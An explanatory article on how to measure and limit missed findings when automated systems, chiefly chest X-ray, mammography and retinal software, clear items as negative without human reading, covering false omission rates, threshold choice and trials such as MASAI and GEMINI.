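# Checking automated "nothing found" judgements when there are too many to read

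## What a "nothing found" judgement is and how its errors are counted

Hospitals, law firms and AI companies use automated systems to sort material that arrives faster than their staff can read it, such as X-rays, emails or transcripts of conversations with AI models. For each item, the system either flags it for a person to read or reports that it found nothing. A report of "nothing found" is called a negative. Most of these systems score every item and report a negative when the score falls below a set value, called the threshold. A negative is a miss, or false negative, if the item contains something the system should have reported. Rule-out is the practice of letting a negative stand without a person reading the item.

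Most of the evidence on misses comes from chest X-rays and breast screening, because researchers in those fields have counted them. The share of material judged negative varies widely between settings. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones without a radiologist. According to the counts they tabulate, the software called 8.5% of films normal in a Danish hospital study and 99.8% in an Indian study of the general population.

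Wrong flags are easier to discover than wrong negatives. A wrong flag sends the item to a reader, who looks and disagrees. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five hospital trusts of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), the staff reporting the films said they dismissed most false flags rapidly (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). A wrong negative leaves the queue looking like the thousands of correct negatives around it, and nobody discovers the error unless someone reads the item or harm appears later. In breast screening, that harm is often an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one is due. A manager can therefore learn the number of false alarms from the ordinary running of the service, but a long spell without complaints is weak evidence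 that there are no misses, so somebody has to look for them.

### From marking spots to clearing whole scans

Computer-aided detection entered medicine in the 1980s as rule-based software that highlighted suspicious areas on an image. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Under the terms of approval described in *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine*, the reader had to interpret the image before the software displayed its marks for a second look at those areas. Doi (2007), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Medical Imaging*, called the computer's output a "second opinion" and distinguished this idea from automated computer diagnosis. Under that arrangement, a missing mark did little harm, at least in principle, because a person had already read the whole image.

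With deep learning, software began to judge whole images rather than individual spots. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* (2019) described a system, trained on more than 470,000 films from a London hospital, that sorted films so that radiologists could see the abnormal ones sooner. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) reported that by 2023 software in some trusts was issuing normal reports by itself for about a fifth of the films that family doctors had requested. In 2024 the Radiological Society of North America quoted the Copenhagen radiologist Louis Lind Plesner on AI tools that could give a normal report "without a human in-the-loop". In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certification that lets its software report clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist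 reading them. Vara says this is the first such certification anywhere for breast AI. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software.

### The measures

Every item falls into one of four cells, depending on what it contains and what the system reported.

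| | Item contains a finding | Item contains no finding |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags it** | true positive | false positive (false alarm) |
| **System reports a negative** | miss (false negative) | true negative |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of items with a real finding that the system flags: true positives divided by the total of the left column.
- Specificity is the share of items without a finding that the system reports as negative: true negatives divided by the total of the right column.
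- Prevalence is the share of all items that contain a finding: the left column divided by everything.
- The false omission rate is the share of negatives that are misses: misses divided by the total of the bottom row. Medical papers usually give its complement, the negative predictive value, so that a negative predictive value of 94% means a false omission rate of 6%.

The false omission rate, the share of negatives that are misses, depends on prevalence as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a system with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity processes 100,000 items, 30% of which contain a finding. Of the 30,000 items with a finding, it flags 28,500 and misses 1,500. Of the 70,000 without one, it correctly reports 56,000 as negative. There are therefore 57,500 negatives, of which 1,500 are misses, so the false omission rate is 2.6%, or about one in 38.

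Now give the same system 100,000 items of which 0.5% contain a finding. It flags 475 of the 500 and misses 25, and it correctly reports 79,600 of the other 99,500 as negative. The false omission rate is 25 in 79,625, about 0.03%, or one negative in 3,185. The system is no better than before, yet its negatives are 83 times less likely to be wrong. In general, with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*:

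false omission rate = (1 − *Se*) × *p* / [(1 − *Se*) × *p* + *Sp* × (1 − *p*)]

A program that reported every item as negative without examining any would have a false omission rate equal to the prevalence. At 0.5% prevalence, its negative predictive value would be 99.5%. A false omission rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the prevalence in the same pile.

Two of the studies in the review by Vasilev and colleagues show how far the measures can pull apart in practice. In the Danish study, where 72% of the films were abnormal, the software flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It called only 130 films normal, though, and 10 of those were misses: a false omission rate of 7.7%. In the Indian study about 0.3% of films were abnormal and the software missed a third of them, 1,011 in all. Those misses lay among 1,010,825 negatives, so the false omission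 rate was 0.1%. Somebody comparing the two on negative predictive value alone would prefer the system that overlooked one abnormal film in three. (The reviewers rated both studies at high risk of bias, and they reconstructed the Indian counts from published percentages, so the figures are better as an illustration than as a ranking of products.)

The reviewers also pooled the studies and found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%, the latter with a confidence interval from 53.0% to 99.7%. The width of this interval has little effect on forecasts of the false omission rate. At 30% prevalence and the pooled sensitivity, raising specificity from 53.0% to 99.7% lowers the false omission rate only from 1.7% to 0.9%. A wrong guess about prevalence causes a much larger error in the forecast, and each site has to find out its own prevalence.

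Readers also need to check which class a source treats as "positive". AuntMinnieEurope reported that the London system had a 73% positive predictive value for identifying normal films. "Positive" there means normal, so in the terms used here 73% is the negative predictive value. Vasilev and colleagues give consistent counts for the same study. Of the 545 films that the system called normal, 147 (27%) were abnormal.

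### The NHS silent trial

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to a commercial model, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. It was a silent trial, in which the software processes live cases but the people looking after the patients do not see its output. The model analysed 63,083 films from adults and classified 50,661 as abnormal and 12,422 as normal. Against the radiologists' reports, it had a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 35% and a negative predictive value of 94%.

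The four cells can be roughly rebuilt from the published percentages. The positive predictive value (the share of flagged films that really were abnormal) was 57%, which gives about 28,900 correctly flagged films and 21,800 false alarms. The model and the radiologist agreed on "normal" for 18.5% of all films, or about 11,670. That leaves some 750 films that the model called normal and the radiologist's report did not, about 6% of the model's negatives. The rebuilt table also puts prevalence at about 47%, which explains how a model with 97% sensitivity can have that many of its negatives look wrong. At 0.5% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a false omission rate of about 0.04%.

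Language-processing software had labelled the written reports "normal" or "abnormal", and 412 of the discrepancies turned out to be errors in those labels. If all 412 were among the 750 disputed negatives, about 340 real disagreements remained, or 2.7% of the negatives. Experts who reviewed the discrepant cases found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle lesions or lesions that overlapped other structures.

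Storey and colleagues report a clinically significant miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 films. Dividing the same 31 misses by the 12,422 films that the model called normal gives 0.25%. A hospital that wants to know how many significant misses the model would add to its whole chest X-ray service should use the first rate, about one for every 2,000 films taken. A doctor considering a single film that the model called normal, or a supervisor working out how many such films must be read to find a miss, needs the second rate, one in 400.

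Neither figure gives the share of clinically significant findings that the model missed. Calculating that share would require counting every film with such a finding, including those the model correctly flagged, which the expert review did not set out to do. The 97% sensitivity does not give this share either, because it covers all abnormalities, including trivial ones.

The all-films rate is a poor measure of the negatives because its denominator includes every film the model flags, whether or not the flag is right. If the model had called only 630 films normal and made the same 31 misses, the rate over all films would still be 0.05%, but one negative in 20 would contain a significant finding that the model missed. The developer's study of automatic reporting in NHS trusts also divides by all films. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*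 reports that 36 films, or 0.77%, were wrongly classified as normal, which implies a total of about 4,700. The software called a fifth of the films normal, so the 36 errors are nearly 4% of the negatives, consistent with the study's negative predictive value of 0.96. Auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 clinically significant.

The definition of a miss affects the miss rate more than the choice of denominator does. In the silent trial, dividing by negatives instead of all films multiplies the rate by five, while changing the definition of a miss from "clinically significant on expert review" to "disagrees with the label" multiplies it by 24. A miss rate is nearly impossible to interpret without both its denominator and its definition of a miss.

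### Misses that a review of disagreements cannot find

The experts in the silent trial reviewed only the cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed. On roughly 11,670 films, 94% of the negatives, the two agreed that there was nothing to report, and those films were counted as true negatives. If both missed the same tumour, the film would still be counted as a true negative, so the 31 recorded misses are a minimum. If the agreed films contained significant findings at the rate already found among all the negatives, one in 400, there would be 29 more misses and the total would nearly double. Comparing the model's output with the radiologist's report cannot show whether this is the case.

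AI and radiologists sometimes miss the same finding. Healthcare in Europe, a trade magazine, reproduces a chest X-ray of a 49-year-old woman with a slightly visible rib fracture that the AI missed at every threshold and the radiologist's report also missed. There is reason to expect their misses to fall on the same cases, since subtle or overlapping lesions are hard for both to detect.

In LungIMPACT, Woznitza and colleagues followed patients until doctors had diagnosed 558 lung cancers, then went back to the original X-rays. The AI had called the X-ray normal in 55 of these cases. In 22 of the 55, the radiology report had recorded an abnormality, so a review of disagreements could have caught the miss. In the other 33, the report was also normal, so reviewing every disagreement would still have left out 60% of the 55 cancers. These 33 patients also waited longest, with a median of 177 days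 from X-ray to diagnosis, against 50 days where only the AI had called the X-ray normal.

Some of the 33 cases may not be reading errors, because X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, and some of these tumours may not have been visible to anyone. The reporting staff could also see the AI's output, so some of the agreement may come from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own reading. More cancers of the same kind had probably not yet been found when follow-up ended on 5 June 2025, because that was only 156 days after the last X-rays and the median delay in this group was 177 days.

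Waiting for harm is a slow way to count misses, and for many kinds of finding no later diagnosis shows whether something was missed. The alternative is to read items whether or not anyone disagreed about them. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of 522 films from one NHS trust and had two radiologists decide by consensus what each film showed. This could reveal a finding that both the AI and the original report had missed, provided the two radiologists saw it. However, a sample of this size may be too small to measure rare misses. Even if the AI had called all 522 films normal, a rate of one significant miss in 400 would put only one or two in the sample, so the number of negatives to audit needs its own calculation.

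## Setting the threshold below which the system may report nothing

With the same scores, the number of misses can vary greatly with the threshold. Raising the threshold clears more items unread but lets more misses through, and lowering it does the reverse. To set it, an organisation first has to decide which findings count and how bad each kind of miss would be. It then has to score a set of its own items and compare the results with a trusted reading, plot the misses against the items cleared, choose a point on that curve, and confirm the choice on live data.

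Some buyers cannot set the threshold because the manufacturer has fixed it and hidden the scores. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes chest X-ray software that gives each type of finding a score from 1 to 100 and treats anything up to 50 as negative. The researchers had no access to scores of 50 or below, so they could not test any other threshold. A buyer who wants to choose the threshold should ask for the raw scores before signing the contract.

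### Deciding what counts as a miss

Radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that "normal" may mean one thing for a healthy young patient and another for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. They want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used to develop and validate their software, because it strongly affects how many X-rays the software can clear. In the NHS sample that Kumar and colleagues examined, the software's false alarms may have included old rib fractures and small, long-standing nodules, which radiologists often see no need to mention and which count as false alarms only if the definition of normal allows them.

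Two Danish studies of hospital films from January 2020 give an idea of how the definition of "normal" affects the number of films that software can clear. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues counted every abnormality, however minor, which left 28% of films as normal. The software they tested, ChestLink, correctly cleared 7.8% of all films at a sensitivity of 99.1%. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), by several of the same researchers, used a looser definition, calling a film "unremarkable" if it showed nothing beyond a list of findings judged too minor to matter. By this definition 37% of films were unremarkable, and a commercial tool correctly cleared 17.5% of all films at a sensitivity of 99.0%. The researchers had also adapted that tool for the purpose, so the definition may explain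 only part of the difference.

In the 2024 study, a radiologist also graded each missed finding as critical, clinically significant or clinically insignificant, without knowing whether the software or the original report had missed it. An organisation should write down its own grades before it looks at any scores, because it is tempting to call a miss trivial when it rules out a convenient threshold.

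### Scoring a local set

The local set should be recent, consecutive items from the service that will use the system. The people who decide what each item contains should not see the system's output. They also need a more reliable reference than the existing reports, which omit whatever the original readers missed.

The choice of reference can greatly change the measured sensitivity. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on the past mammograms of 115,973 women in five NHS screening services. The system's sensitivity was 54.1% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, but 91.3% on the same scores when they counted only the cancers that the original screening had detected. The lower figure includes cancers found between screens or at the next one,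 some of which may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram. Counting only the cancers detected at the original screening leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed.

The set must also contain enough items with findings. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites an emergency department's sample of 346 chest X-rays, of which four showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The software missed one of the four, but four cases are too few to measure its sensitivity.

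To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of findings, a hospital would have to test it on about 300 items with findings and see no misses. At the prevalence in the 2024 Danish study, that would take about 480 films. At 0.76%, the cancer rate in one large set of American mammograms, it would take nearly 40,000. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a less ambitious aim, measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points, requires only 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, from 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

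If there are enough items, it is worth choosing the threshold on one part of them and measuring the misses on the other, because a threshold that just avoids the misses in one set of films will usually do a little worse on the next.

### Plotting misses against items cleared

The 2024 Danish study gives enough figures to work through the trade-off. It predates the current generation of models, and its films are older still, so it illustrates the method but doesn't predict how software on sale today would perform. The study used one film from each of 1,961 adults at four hospitals, and 62.8% of the films had a remarkable finding. The software scored each film for 85 separate findings, the vendor put those scores on a common scale, and the highest became the film's score. The last column below shows how many extra normal films are cleared for each extra miss, compared with the row above or,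 in the top row, with clearing nothing.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Normals cleared per 1,000 films | Misses per 1,000 films | Normals cleared per added miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 91 | 0.6 | 145 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 175 | 6.3 | 15 |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 196 | 12.6 | 3 |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% spares radiologists from reading 84 more normal films in every 1,000 and adds between five and six misses, or about 15 films spared per extra miss. Lowering it again to 98.0% spares them only 21 more films and adds six misses, or about three films per extra miss. This drop is hard to see in the overall average. At 98.0% the software clears 16 normal films per miss, close to the ratio for the first step, even though nearly half of its misses were added in the second.

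The 99.9% sensitivity in the top row is uncertain because the software missed only about one of the study's 1,231 films with a finding. One miss in a sample of that size is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.45%, which would mean nearly three misses per 1,000 films instead of 0.6.

The marginal price also depends on prevalence. If a change of threshold raises specificity by Δ*Sp* and lowers sensitivity by Δ*Se*, then at prevalence *p*:

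normals cleared per added miss = (Δ*Sp* / Δ*Se*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

With the Danish sensitivities and specificities but a prevalence of 5%, lowering sensitivity to 99.0% would clear about 480 more normal films per added miss, and lowering it from 99.0% to 98.0% would clear about 107. A threshold that is too risky for an emergency department may therefore be reasonable in a screening programme. In the review by Vasilev and colleagues, software at visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates had a sensitivity of 96.2%, lower than any in the table. But only about 1.5% of the 1.3 million films were abnormal, and the software cleared roughly 1,250 normal films for each abnormal film it missed.

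Results from other hospitals do not fall on a single curve. A prospective study of 20,944 films in Singapore, also in the review, found a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 69.1%. By the reviewers' counts, that is 272 normal films cleared and 14 misses per 1,000 films, a better trade-off than the loosest Danish setting. In a Dutch study from the same review, both measures were lower, at 92.0% and 60.0%. The products, patients and definitions of "abnormal" all differed, so a hospital cannot determine its own curve from a study done elsewhere.

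### Severity and the human baseline

A count of misses treats a faint old scar and a tumour alike. To see whether software and radiologists make different kinds of mistake, the Danish researchers set the threshold so that the software's sensitivity matched that of the original radiology reports, at 87.2%. Each then missed 158 of the 1,231 films with a remarkable finding, but the misses differed in severity:

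| Grade of missed finding | Software | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) |

Only the difference in critical findings was statistically significant. The software's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. At that point it missed about 57 films in total, so matching the radiologists on critical misses meant making only about a third as many mistakes overall. The lead author, Louis Lind Plesner, says in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), that this is likely because radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret a film, and the software does not.

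The severity of the misses also matters when judging the last step in the threshold table, from 99.0% to 98.0%. RSNA reproduces the film of a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had noticed it and referred her for a CT scan. The software flagged the film at the 99.0% setting but missed it at 98.0%. The same happened with a possibly misplaced central venous catheter. This step cleared 41 extra films in this sample and added a dozen or so misses, of which at least two were therefore critical.

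ChestLink's lead over the original reports in the 2023 study does not remove these worries, because much of it comes from how a miss was defined. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of abnormal films, while the reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3%. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, 190 of the 299 findings absent from the reports were unremarkable ones, which these hospitals do not routinely report. Without the films in that category, the reports' sensitivity would be at most 88%, close to the 87.2% in the later study.

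ChestLink also flagged 309 of the 429 normal films, a specificity of 28%, compared with 91.8% for the radiologists. The researchers said that comparing the two was not meaningful, because the developer had optimised the software solely to avoid misses, whereas a radiologist has to avoid false alarms too. A radiologist who called nearly everything abnormal could probably miss as few. The software missed one of 617 critical findings and the radiologists' reports missed 39 of 597. That difference is harder to dismiss, since any radiologist would be expected to report such findings, but the software's result came with the same high rate of false alarms.

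Even when the software is more sensitive than the radiologists, rule-out can reduce the number of findings a service misses only if the radiologists read the flagged films better than before. They can still miss what they missed originally, and the software can add misses of its own. At 98.0% sensitivity, the software in the 2024 study would have missed about 25 films, while the radiologists' reports missed 158. If the radiologists had read the flagged films exactly as they did originally, the service would have missed between 158 and 183, depending on how much the two sets of misses overlapped.

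### Counting the misses that rule-out adds

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a method for choosing a threshold in breast screening. They scored 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. Doctors had diagnosed 864 cancers within 12 months of these mammograms, a prevalence of 0.76%. Because radiologists had already read every mammogram, the researchers could look up the outcome of each one that a given threshold would rule out.

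They compute three versions of the false omission rate. At a threshold of 0.20, where the model rules out 85,220 mammograms, or 75% of the total, the calculation runs as follows:

- The gross rate counts every cancer among the ruled-out mammograms. There are 223, or 0.26%.
- The net rate leaves out the cancers that the radiologists had also missed, since ruling those mammograms out loses nothing. There are 82 of these, which leaves 141 cancers, or 0.17%.
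- The adjusted net rate also gives credit for cancers that radiologists originally missed but might find in the smaller pile. The model retained 66 such cancers. If radiologists now found 30% of them, about 20, the net loss would fall to 121, or 0.14%.

At a threshold of 0.05, the model rules out only 36% of mammograms. These contain 49 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 30. The remaining mammograms contain 129 cancers that radiologists originally missed, and finding 30% of them would add about 39 detections, more than the 30 lost. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a threshold at which the expected number of missed cancers does not rise.

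The 30% is an assumption, though, and nobody knows the real figure. There are reasons to expect some improvement, since radiologists would read fewer mammograms, a larger share of them would contain cancer, and the readers would know that the model had selected them. Bernstein and colleagues tried four values. Their results imply these limits on how much a clinic could rule out without a net increase in missed cancers:

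| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now find | Highest threshold with no net increase in misses | Mammograms ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

If radiologists found none of them, every threshold in the study that ruled out any mammograms would lose some cancers. The amount of work a clinic can safely save therefore depends heavily on how many of them its radiologists would find, which it would have to measure first. Bernstein and colleagues propose an experiment in which radiologists read the same cases without the model and then with it at several thresholds. Trials of actual reading policies can test the combined effect more directly.

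The method has other limits. It treats all cancers as equal in its main analysis, follows women for only a year, and applies the same rate of extra detection at every threshold, although the researchers expect the real rate to vary. Even when the net change is zero, some women lose a diagnosis they would have had, while others gain one. In its favour, the 0.20 threshold would have ruled out 5,803 women without cancer whom the radiologists had called back for further tests.

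The paper calls the 0.20 threshold "mathematically optimal" because it maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This is optimal only for someone who values a percentage point of sensitivity exactly as much as a percentage point of specificity. Under this rule, the number of normal films that must be cleared to justify one more miss depends only on prevalence, regardless of how much harm a miss does. At a prevalence of 0.76%, the rule would keep raising the threshold until each additional missed cancer allowed no more than about 131 additional mammograms to be correctly cleared. At the 62.8% prevalence of the Danish chest films, it would accept an additional miss for every 0.6 normal films cleared, which no hospital would want.

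With expected-utility methods, the organisation states that exchange rate openly, as the relative value of each outcome. Such values are hard to define and harder to justify, as Bernstein and colleagues object, but choosing a threshold implies them anyway. In their data, moving from 0.05 to 0.20 saves 44,093 readings and misses 111 more cancers that radiologists had originally caught, or about 400 readings saved per additional cancer missed. Moving from 0.20 to 0.50 saves only about 110 readings per additional cancer missed. A clinic that chooses 0.20 has accepted missing another cancer to save 400 readings but not to save 110, and it may as well discuss those numbers beforehand.

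### Misses that a stricter threshold does not recover

Lowering the threshold helps with real findings that the system scored just below it, but does little for findings that the system hardly recognises. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, tested both situations on 6,904 photographs of the retina from a hospital in Seoul. At least one author is affiliated with VUNO, the company that makes the software. Three retina specialists had each independently read every photograph, so the researchers could simulate a service that accepted the software's negatives and had a specialist read only the rest. They judged each specialist against the other two and left out photographs on which those two disagreed.

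The researchers had chosen a threshold for each disease on separate data, aiming for a sensitivity of 99%. With these thresholds, the specialists' average sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. The software must therefore have missed at least 3.3% of the cases, so its sensitivity on the new photographs was at most about 96.7%. The specialists' sensitivity fell from 85.7% to 84.5% for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, and did not change for blocked retinal veins.

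Park and colleagues then repeated the simulation with stricter thresholds, aiming for 99.5%. For diabetic retinopathy, the loss of sensitivity shrank from about three percentage points to about one, and the share of photographs needing a specialist rose only from 7–8% to 8–9%. For macular degeneration, the share rose from 14–17% to 18–22%, with little gain in sensitivity.

The missed photographs suggest why. When the researchers counted a flag for any of the three diseases as a referral to a specialist, 12 misses remained. Specialists had labelled seven of these as macular degeneration, but three of the seven showed tissue loss associated with severe short-sightedness. The specialists had no "other abnormality" category and may have used the nearest label available. The software looked for features of the three diseases, and a photograph can be clearly abnormal without showing any of them.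 No threshold fully solves that problem. The remedy is to widen the list of findings the system detects or to send such cases to a person by some other rule.

Adding findings increases the reading workload, because each one brings its own flags. Specialists had to read between 7% and 17% of the photographs for single diseases, but 28–30% for all three together. Leaving out disputed photographs also made the workload look lighter than it would be in practice. For macular degeneration, the software flagged 19.6% of the full set, compared with 13.5–16.8% of the photographs on which the specialists agreed. A local test set should therefore keep its ambiguous items.

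### Confirming the threshold on live data

Even a threshold based on local data can be wrong by the time the system goes live. After their retrospective study, Kelly and colleagues connected Google's system to two London screening services, covering 12 sites, from November 2023 to February 2024. The clinicians did not see its output. The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service using historical data, mostly from 2016, and planned to review the thresholds after about two weeks.

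It was then too early for follow-up to show which women had cancer, so the researchers used the recall rate, the share of women whom a reader would call back for tests. They wanted the system's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. The system's rate was 11.3% in one service and 12.3% in the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the reader. They raised the thresholds, and over the following weeks the system recalled 6.7% of women in the first service and 10% in the second. The human reader recalled 4.7% in each, so only the first service met the target.

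The system distinguished cancers from normal breasts as well in the live data as in the historical data. Its area under the curve, the probability that a breast with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.98 in both, but the scores as a whole had shifted upwards. Kelly and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to several causes, including newer X-ray machines, human readers who were recalling fewer women, and a different mix of patients. Even in the historical data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on the older model from the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues expect that changing the threshold can correct moderate shifts like this one, but that a substantial change in imaging may require retraining the model.

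Their procedure also makes sense for rule-out. The service runs the system silently, compares the share of items it flags with the share expected from the local set, and adjusts the threshold before any negative stands without a reading. The share of flags is available within days, but it is an indirect check that cannot show how many cancers a higher threshold would miss, and the whole live study included only 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women. The share also varied considerably from week to week, which makes a small shift hard to distinguish from chance. In London the scores drifted upwards and caused an obvious excess of recalls. Had they drifted downwards, the system would have reported more negatives and the workload would have fallen, which a busy service might easily have mistaken for an improvement.

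## Deciding which negatives a person reads

Once an organisation has set the threshold, it has to decide what happens to the items below it. It can have one or two people read every negative, move the negatives to the back of the queue, or leave them unread. Researchers have tested these choices most thoroughly in breast screening. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, which gives researchers a standard for judging arrangements with less human reading. When the two radiologists disagree, a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

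### Two readers for every negative

Keeping both readers saves no work, but software can still act as an extra check on them. In the German programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, for example, two radiologists read every examination. The GEMINI study, reported by de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, tested an extra check on 10,889 women at a screening service in Aberdeen. Two people read each woman's mammograms in the usual way, without seeing the software's output. If they decided against recall but the software would have recalled the woman, two or three senior readers looked again. The senior readers reviewed 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in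 addition to the 106 that double reading had found. Four of the 11 had been missed despite a third human opinion, given at arbitration because the original readers disagreed.

De Vries and colleagues used the same data to simulate an arrangement they call "triage negatives". One person reads every mammogram. If that person decides against recall and the software also classifies the mammogram as negative, the examination counts as normal without a second human reading. Otherwise, a second person reads it too. At one of the vendor's preset thresholds, this would have cut human readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2% without missing any of the 106 cancers.

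In this sample, the second reader found no cancers among the mammograms that the first reader and the software had both cleared. But with none of 106 cancers lost, the true loss could still be up to about 3%, and the count leaves out cancers that routine screening missed, because three-year follow-up was not yet available. The first readers also knew that a colleague would read every mammogram after them, and they might have read differently if most mammograms had no second reader.

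GEMINI also shows why a reading rule must cover items the system never scored. An old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, and the software rejected another 1,260 examinations as outside its intended use. Both groups still had the normal double reading, so no one went unchecked. In a service that treats the absence of a flag as a negative, a similar fault could clear thousands of examinations that neither a person nor the software had looked at.

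### One reader for most negatives

The best evidence for using a single reader comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared standard double reading with a procedure based on Transpara, a commercial system that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% scored 10.

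The radiologists could see the score as they read, and they switched on the software's marks at the end to check for anything they had overlooked. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the software was obviously wrong. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers over two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers used to calculate the rates.

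| MASAI | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. The trial's main aim was to show that this did not lead to many more interval cancers. The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which a new method passes if the data rule out its being worse than the existing method by more than a margin set in advance. In MASAI, the margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers.

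The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is within the margin, so the procedure narrowly passed. At the control group's rate, the interval is equivalent to between about 62 fewer and 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The trial therefore makes a large increase unlikely, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equal or that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the counts, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The same caution applies to the smaller number of large or aggressive interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively.

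The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but the number of interval cancers matters more for deciding how many people should read the negatives. Gommers and colleagues' sensitivity figures match the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The extra detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so, chance aside, most of the additional 76 would not have come to light within two years under double reading. Many of them may be dangerous cancers that radiologists caught early, and some may never have caused harm.

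The result also applies only to the whole procedure. Hernström and colleagues removed a reader from most examinations, but they also showed the remaining reader a risk score and marked suspicious areas. No trial supports removing the reader without adding these aids. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be faint on a mammogram, in the AI-supported group and 40 in the other group. The difference may be due to chance, but a service that copies the procedure should count missed cancers by type as well as in total. The trial used one brand of X-ray machine and one AI system, in a country where radiologists recall only about 2% of women.

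### Reading the negatives later

Hospitals can also have a person read every item and use the software only to set the order, with flagged items first. This doesn't reduce the number of readings, but it is meant to get help sooner to patients with serious findings. The drawback is that when the software misses a finding, the reading that might correct the error is delayed.

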